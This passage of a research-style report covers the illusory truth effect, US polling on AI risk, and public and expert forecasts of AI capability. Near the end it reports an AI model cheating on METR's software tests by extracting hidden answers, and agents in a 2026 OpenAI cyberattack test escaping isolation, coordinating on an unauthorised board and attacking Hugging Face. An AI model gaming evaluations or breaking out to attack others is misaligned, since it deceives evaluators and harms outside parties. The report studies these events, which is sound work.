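|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 3.57 | 4.32 | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Climate sceptics | 2.88 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.78 |

As expected, participants believed the scientists' claims more than the sceptics', but reading a claim once beforehand increased belief in both kinds. The two increases did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, the earlier reading raised the average rating of the sceptics' claims above the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

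In the second experiment, participants also sorted the claims by whose views they expressed, and repetition raised ratings even for claims they attributed to sceptics. The estimated rating for these claims was 2.46 when new and 3.14 when repeated. Among the 36 people most concerned about climate change, ratings of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50 with repetition.

The samples were small, especially after the researchers excluded people who looked up answers or failed a check for automated responses. In the second experiment, each person saw only two repeated sceptical claims and two new ones. Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so participants who came to believe them were not always mistaken.

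Participants rated new sceptical claims at around 3, so they were far from certain the claims were false. A person can accept that humans are warming the climate without knowing whether a particular statement about glaciers or past temperatures is correct. A non-expert who trusts the right experts can therefore start with more accurate beliefs and still become more confident in false claims when they are repeated.

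### Ability, age and professional experience

Intelligence seems to offer little protection against repetition. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) summarises large experiments by De Keersmaecker and colleagues in which the truth effect was unrelated to cognitive ability and to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist a quick but wrong answer. However, DiFonzo and colleagues found that sceptical people were slightly less influenced by repetition.

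Studies of age are harder to reconcile. Brashier and colleagues found that stored knowledge tended to protect older adults but not younger ones. Henderson and colleagues found that repetition affected older people more than younger ones when the test followed immediately, but slightly less after a month. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite work by Lin and colleagues in which even professional fact-checkers believed repeated claims more.

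Some of the null results may reflect poor measurement. Calio and colleagues ran two experiments in which people took the test more than once. In the first, 166 people took it in sessions about a week apart. A person's susceptibility in one session poorly predicted their susceptibility in another, probably because each score contained so much random error.

### Judging truth at the first encounter

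Researchers have had more success reducing the effect of repetition by asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it than they have had finding people who resist the effect. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect of repetition was 0.10 in studies that asked for this judgment, and the confidence interval included zero. The effect was 0.42 when people did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 when they only read or listened. The difference remained after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies.

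Attention alone does not explain the benefit. Studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds at first exposure found larger repetition effects than those with shorter or self-paced presentation, though this result depended on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing data. Giving people unlimited time at the test did not help either. Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the effect persisted even though participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. The benefit seems to come from asking early on whether a claim is true.

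Asking people whether a claim is true may protect them by prompting them to recall relevant knowledge, but it can also work when they have none. Bell and colleagues tested it with claims about invented brands, which nobody could have known anything about. In an earlier experiment, people just read the claims and showed an ordinary illusory truth effect. In a second experiment, 519 people rated the truth of each claim at first exposure and again in the test phase, and they gave repeated and new claims similar ratings. This held whether most of the claims came with an advertising label or with a label naming a scientific study.

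Bell and colleagues think that people sometimes store a "true" or "false" judgment with a claim and recall it later, instead of relying on how easy the claim is to process. Their data give this some support. When participants first rated the claims, they put less trust in those labelled as advertising, and they still rated these slightly lower at the test. The difference at the test was not significant when participants had only read the claims beforehand.

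Stored judgments can also preserve mistakes. If a beginner first judges a false medical claim to be true, recalling that judgment a day later will not correct it. The technique stops repetition from increasing belief, but the original judgment still depends on how plausible the claim seems and what the person knows about the source.

The protection also fades. Bell and colleagues tested people after about a minute of arithmetic, but they cite work by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week. Ye and colleagues estimate that the protection lasts roughly two days at most. Someone who carefully judges a claim may therefore find it more believable a week later because they have seen it before.

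### Warnings and signs that a claim is false

General warnings have had little measurable effect. Ye and colleagues found an average repetition effect of 0.34 in studies that told people before the first exposure that some statements might be false, and 0.44 in studies that did not. The difference was not significant once they accounted for other study features. Warnings just before the test also made almost no difference, with averages of 0.38 and 0.37.

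These comparisons are between studies, and many studies that warned people may also have asked them to judge truth, which could hide a benefit of the warning. Individual experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Jalbert and colleagues reduced the illusory truth effect by warning people before exposure, and Zajdler and Schnuerch cite evidence that telling people about the effect weakens it without removing it.

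A vague warning may fail because people respond to it sensibly. Someone who learns that many statements in an experiment are false should lower their belief in repeated and new statements equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. That difference should shrink only if the warning applies especially to statements they have already seen.

Signs that a particular statement is false, such as feedback, wording that expresses doubt, or information that the speaker is unreliable, protect much better against repetition. Across 40 effect sizes, Ye and colleagues found an average of −0.18 when people received such a sign, meaning they rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. The average was 0.43 when people received no sign and 0.70 when they received a sign that the statement was true.

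| Sign that a statement is false | Estimated change in the effect of repetition | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Label | 0.04 | 5 |

These figures appear to be changes relative to statements with no sign. Their average, weighted by the number of effect sizes, is −0.68, close to the overall adjusted difference of −0.66 between signs of falsehood and no sign. If they are such changes, labels barely changed the illusory truth effect.

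The ranking is uncertain because there are only five effect sizes for labels and two for immediate feedback. Wording may matter, since Ye and colleagues cite a study in which a "disputed" label had little impact but a more explicit label such as "false" eliminated the effect. The benefit of telling people that a source is unreliable may depend on whether they remember the warning when they judge the claim.

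### Protection without knowing the answer

Most of these protections require someone to know whether the claim is true. A fact-checker can supply that knowledge, but a non-expert then has to decide whether to trust the fact-checker. Incorrect feedback would probably be as persuasive as correct feedback, because the people in these experiments could not check it. Ye and colleagues' figure of 0.70 for statements marked as true suggests how much a mistaken endorsement might add to the effect of repetition, although its advantage over the figure for unmarked statements depended on how they filled in missing data.

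Bell and colleagues found that asking whether a claim is true protected against repetition even without any knowledge of the subject, but it is hard to remember to do. Their participants had to rate every claim, whereas people scrolling through the news seldom stop to rate anything. They would also need to judge each claim when they first met it, before they had any reason to suspect that it would come up again. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that repetition did not reliably increase belief in headlines phrased as questions. Readers might get some of the same benefit by mentally turning an uncertain claim into a question, but these experiments did not test that.

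Even people who completely resisted the effect of repetition would not necessarily be more accurate. In the earlier example with 80 statements, the tendency to believe repeated claims lowered accuracy when most of those claims were false but raised it when most were true. Non-experts who cannot tell whether most of the claims they hear repeated are true do not know whether resisting the effect would help them.

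## What the public believes about AI risk and where those beliefs come from

AI is a technical subject for most people. They can see that a chatbot has given a bad answer, but they depend on others to learn how AI might affect employment or whether people could lose control of it. Opinion surveys include questions about both everyday harms and human extinction. Most recent surveys cover the United States.

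### Which harms people expect

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents two surveys of a probability-based panel, meaning the pollsters chose at random whom to invite. They interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and most took part both times. Participants said what type of impact they thought AI would have on 13 areas over the next ten years. The table shows which survey included each area.

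| Area | Positive | Negative | Not sure | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | 10% | Feb–Mar |
| Government services | 24% | 31% | 17% | Feb–Mar |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | 7% | Jun–Jul |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | 17% | Feb–Mar |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% | 10% | Feb–Mar |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | 26% | Feb–Mar |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% | 14% | Feb–Mar |
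| The environment | 15% | 48% | 15% | Jun–Jul |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% | 30% | Feb–Mar |
| Accuracy of online news | 12% | 51% | 9% | Jun–Jul |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | 7% | Jun–Jul |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | 12% | Jun–Jul |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | 8% | Jun–Jul |

The remaining people expected equal positive and negative effects. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm. The answers about China are hard to interpret because a "negative" impact on competition could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous.

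Across the United States, 39% of people in the summer expected a negative impact and 18% a positive one, almost the same as in the spring. Individual answers in the two surveys correlated at 0.64, so many people seem to hold fairly stable views.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Of these, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Pew's figure is higher than Annenberg's 58%, but Annenberg asked about ten years rather than 20 and let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal, which 23% did.

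Pew also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after the release of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in June 2026. This resembles the pattern in experiments, where the first few encounters with a statement raise belief the most. But Pew's question measures a feeling about AI in general, and most people inclined to worry may already have been worried by 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports that concern among young adults has kept rising, which the national figure doesn't show.

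### Risks to society and to oneself

Americans see more risk from AI to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 49% rated AI as mostly or very risky for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. If the sample is representative, participants' own risk should on average match the average American's. So unless a minority faces most of the danger, people are either overestimating the risk to others or underestimating their own.

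Answers about jobs show a similar gap. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults in March 2026 by dialling random phone numbers, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% feared it would make their own job obsolete. These answers are compatible, because if AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, the 70% would be right and nine in ten workers would keep their jobs.

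YouGov (2026) found the same pattern when it surveyed 1,099 adults from its volunteer panel between 31 March and 2 April. It found that 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. One possible reason is that people know their own jobs first-hand but learn about other people's from the news, which favours striking cases. However, a general tendency to be optimistic about oneself would produce the same gap.

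### How the wording changes answers about extinction

The share of people who appear to fear human extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (MarketingProfs) found that in late 2024 only 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. Some of the difference may reflect a real rise in concern, but people can also agree that AI could threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely to end the human race.

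YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Anyone concerned that AI will do this should also be concerned that a technology will, because AI is a technology. Yet in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI specifically. The polls were separate, so events between them may explain the difference. The difference also resembles the conjunction fallacy, since naming AI may bring to mind a particular danger that "a technology" does not.

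Worrying about a disaster is also different from thinking it likely, since people can reasonably worry about an unlikely one. From 13 to 15 September 2026, a Politico survey of 2,064 adults asked instead about the size of the risk. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combines all three groups. However, "moderate risk" has no agreed meaning, so one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for 40%.

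People who call an outcome "likely" in a survey may not be stating a probability. In an older YouGov poll, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 62% of an act of God, so at least 32% must have called both of those likely. Those answers are hard to justify if "likely" means more probable than not, since humanity can be wiped out only once. Many respondents probably meant only that each cause was plausible.

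### What people say shapes their views

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Using AI gives people first-hand evidence about whether chatbots are reliable, but little evidence about whether AI will reduce employment or escape human control.

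People also mention the companies that make AI. When YouGov had an AI system interview people about the technology, 32% talked about corporate responsibility, a theme that included worries about the profit motive. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most people also hear about AI through news and conversation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it.

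These answers do not show what caused anyone's belief. Someone may have been uneasy about AI first and noticed the companies' motives later. In the experiments on repetition, people believed repeated statements more even when they did not recognise them, so they could not have named repetition as a reason.

In a Clearer Thinking study of 16 concerns about AI, demographic characteristics such as age, gender and politics accounted for only 8% of the differences in how concerned people were. People worried least about the suffering of AI systems, and Clearer Thinking suggests that many find AI consciousness implausible or do not think AI deserves moral consideration.

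### The message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI people find most compelling. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the paper argues for campaigns that do so. The researchers ran the test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels with demographic quotas.

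The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, including human extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average. A message scored above zero if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

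Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

The scores are relative because each question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score below zero even if people find all of them convincing. The test shows that messages about existential risk were less compelling than messages about jobs, but they may still have an effect.

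"Compelling" could mean that a message seems true, matters to the reader's own life or makes the reader want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues emphasise personal relevance, arguing that people engage more with dangers they can relate to themselves. But people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked messages about children second. Both groups apparently weren't thinking only of their own jobs and families.

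The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they did not observe whether anyone did. There is reason to doubt that people would, because participants in the researchers' own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Existential risk may also have come last because people find it implausible. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 42% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and a person who believes this has little reason to expect a loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a better test, researchers would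 ask people to rate each message's truth and its relevance to their lives, then give them a real petition to sign, and compare them with people who had seen no message.

### A real incident and expert warnings

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tried two scripts on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

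The second script replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that the example made catastrophic risks seem plausible to people who had dismissed them as scaremongering.

The groups provide only limited evidence because there was no control group and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. Engagious also does not say who commissioned the work, which looked for a persuasive case for regulation. Still, the result fits the idea that people judge claims by their plausibility, since people who learn that an AI system has broken out of a test know one more fact that is consistent with a larger disaster.

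If such an incident shows that the first step in the earlier five-step forecast has happened, it should raise a person's estimate of the whole sequence from 33% to 41%. The increase should be larger if the incident also makes the other steps seem more likely, but a vivid example can make a person overlook how many uncertain steps remain.

The second script also prompted people to mention films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script referred to science fiction and Hollywood, so people may not have been thinking of the films beforehand. Trippenbach and colleagues think fiction helps people imagine a loss of control but can also make the danger seem to belong in films. Familiarity could therefore make the danger seem more real or less real, much as repetition made people more likely to call a statement true or to call it fake news, depending on what they were asked.

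National polls don't show a general jump in pessimism after the attack. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the attack and several prominent warnings, the figure was 53%. But the question was about daily life, so people may have become more worried about catastrophes without changing their answer.

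Political differences have grown in some polls. YouGov reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Both groups have presumably heard far more about AI since 2023, so exposure alone cannot explain why only one changed. Trust in the people issuing the warnings may matter, as it did in the experiment with claims by Trump and Biden, but these polls did not measure trust.

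### Whether people who know more hold different views

Annenberg grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. "Light" users had used it from once to a few times, and "heavy" users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expected impact of AI | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
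| Negative for education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The figures for medical research come from the spring survey and the others from the summer. Heavy users were much more positive about AI overall, but expected harm to jobs and privacy just as often as people who never used it. They may be more positive because using AI teaches them what it does well, or because people who like AI use it more. Both explanations are consistent with heavy users still worrying about jobs and privacy.

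Heavy users had also heard more about AI. In the summer survey, 91% of them had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of non-users. Heavy users have probably heard more claims about both AI's benefits and its dangers, so their answers cannot show how hearing either kind of claim more often affects belief.

People who use AI or say they understand it have been more worried than others about extinction. In the older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. These people rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read many alarming articles may feel well informed without understanding how the systems work.

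General education makes little difference to perceived risk. Eom and colleagues found that 48% of people with a four-year degree rated AI as mostly or very risky for society, the same share as people with no more than a high-school education. Graduates were somewhat more likely to rate it as mostly or very beneficial (28% compared with 21%).

### AI researchers and the public

People who work on AI are more positive about it than the public. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world in June and July 2024. They compared some of the answers with those from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

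| | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different countries and years, and only about 5% of the researchers contacted completed theirs. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

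The gap does not show which group is right. Researchers know more about how AI works, but they chose careers in it and may gain from its success. The public may give more weight to who will bear the losses. Neither group has had feedback on whether its predictions about future catastrophes are correct.

The two groups agreed more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent and cybercrime. A survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, suggests that researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see serious danger in it. 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

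O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 7% the impact on jobs. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. O'Donovan and colleagues counted this separately from existential risk, although many people consider it a possible cause of extinction.

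O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as evidence that extinction is too prominent in public debate. It shows that few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry, but because each could name only one, the other 97% may include people who think extinction is unlikely but possible, as well as people who dismiss it. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could say they were concerned about human survival without ranking it above anything else.

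## Public expectations about AI compared with what happened

Most claims about AI risk concern events that may be years away, so nobody can yet say which are right. Some shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked.

### How long a task AI could complete

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year.

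The length of a task here means how long it takes a skilled human. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation times human experts on most of the tasks, records how often each model succeeds, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

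P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ],

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 3.1-hour tasks, *k* is about 0.84, and the curve predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks and 64% on eight-hour tasks. METR calls 16 hours this model's 50% *time horizon* and 3.1 hours its 80% time horizon. Neither figure is the time a model can work unattended, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

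When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling time this implies, starting from 1.5 hours | 8.4 months | 7.1 months | 6.9 months |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

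On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The public had expected the horizon to double by the end of the year, but it doubled in under three weeks. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it was probably testing the model while people were answering the survey.

The year's longest horizon can only rise, so the public's median forecast is already too low unless METR revises the figure. But the six-minute shortfall is trivial given how imprecise these estimates are. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR also changes its estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger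 set of tasks, but still had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

All three median forecasts implied slower growth than in the recent past. METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the average rate from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. A doubling every seven months would give 3.4 hours, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. They may have relied on the longer record, which would have been reasonable because nobody knew whether the recent acceleration would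 last.

The groups were much further apart on when the horizon would reach eight hours. From 3.1 hours in May 2026, it would reach eight hours in late October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every seven. The public's median forecast was 2037. People who knew the current figure could make the nearer forecast by adding something to it, but the later forecast depended more on whether they thought rapid growth would continue.

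### Later measurements

METR's next attempt did not produce a score that it considered reliable. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

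METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. So all three medians for 2026 will probably be too low, although the final score may depend on which version of METR's tasks the Forecasting Research Institute uses.

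Success on METR's tasks also differs from success at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR warns that its tasks have clearer instructions and easier scoring than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates on the company's own research for its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

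Someone who doubted in April that AI would soon do three hours of skilled work reliably would have been wrong about METR's tasks but right about OpenAI's, at least until October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The survey asked for a forecast of METR's measure, so it is fair to score the public's answer against that measure. But the error does not show that the public underestimated how useful AI would be in ordinary jobs.

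### Whether experts made the same mistake

Experts have also underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

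AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 surprised both superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Superforecasters scored 0.95 and experts 0.84, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A single bad score does not prove poor judgment, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

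Cotra, who works at METR, describes a similar mistake. In January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when METR had raised its highest estimate from about 5 hours to about 12, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The 169 people in the 2022 tournament did not include a sample of the public, so its scores cannot show whether the public would have done worse. According to Epoch AI, another of the institute's projects, ForecastBench, compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters and the general public. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and databases on subjects such as economics and armed conflict, so a low score for the public would not necessarily mean that people are poor at forecasting AI.

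The 2026 survey, which included the public, therefore provides the most direct comparison. The public's forecast for the end of the year was 0.4 hours lower than the experts', a small difference compared with how far off both forecasts will probably be. The public sample comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years, so its members may know more about AI than most people.

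In the summer of 2025, the survey's participants forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity, for example, is at level 8. Nine months later, the average expected level had risen by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but by only 0.07 among the public. Members of the public may have heard less about recent progress or doubted that progress on tests would change society. It is too early to tell how accurate any group's forecasts are.

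The public expected slow progress in AI but was not optimistic about its effects. Only 42% expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. People can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right about whether it will do harm.

### The attack of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that Engagious described to its focus groups took place in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI says its safety research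 grew significantly faster after the incident.

A year earlier, many people would probably have taken this story for science fiction. Confirming that guess would require a survey from before July 2026 on how plausible people found such an attack. Participants in Engagious's focus groups reacted with horror, which suggests that the attack surprised them, but they already knew it had happened.

People who followed AI testing had some reason to expect trouble, because about two weeks before the attack METR had described how GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weaknesses in its tests to find out about hidden scoring material. Readers of that report knew that a model might break the rules of a test to get a better score, so they might have found an attack on an outside company less far-fetched.

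Warning signs are easy to find once an event has happened. Many reports about AI describe worrying behaviour, and most of that behaviour may never lead to an attack on a company. A careful reader of the METR report would have thought an attack more likely, but probably not likely enough to predict one that month.

### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, AI models were outperforming experts on some written tests of biology, so it seemed plausible that they could help people with little training do complex laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other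 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The observed difference was far from statistically significant. Part of the forecasters' error was unrelated to AI, since they also expected about twice as many people to succeed with the internet alone as actually did. They apparently underestimated how hard the laboratory work was.

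Because the trial had only nine successes in total, its results are much clearer for absolute gains than for relative ones. Forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the results suggests that the gain was at most about 7 points. Their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, however, is inside the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

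Other results suggest AI gave some help. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

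Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration, so the difficulty of the work alone does not explain the contrast. The idea that AI helps seems to have become more plausible to people who couldn't test it and less plausible to those who could. But the AI group may actually have made more progress, so those without AI may have been right that it would have helped somewhat.

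Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests miss the manual skills that laboratory work requires, and that novices may not recognise a model's wrong advice. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People can easily overlook these obstacles because success in the laboratory seems to follow naturally from high test scores.

The result applies to models from mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them. Later models or more practised users might do better. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so the trial does not show what a novice could do alone. They caution against using the trial to estimate the worst outcome that the most advanced AI could make possible.

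### Drawing conclusions from chosen cases

The attack and the biology trial are useful examples because, in both, what sounded plausible seems not to have matched what happened. For the same reason, they cannot show how often such mismatches occur. Suppose people judge 200 claims about AI before anyone knows the outcomes.

| | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 plausible claims | 80 | 20 |
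| 100 implausible claims | 10 | 90 |

Plausibility is a good guide here, since judging by it gives the right answer for 170 of the 200 claims (85%). A writer looking for surprises could still choose from ten implausible claims that came true and 20 plausible ones that did not. If plausibility were useless, there would be more such cases, but the writer could easily find one of each kind either way. By Bayes' theorem, one example of each should therefore hardly change anyone's view of how well plausibility works.

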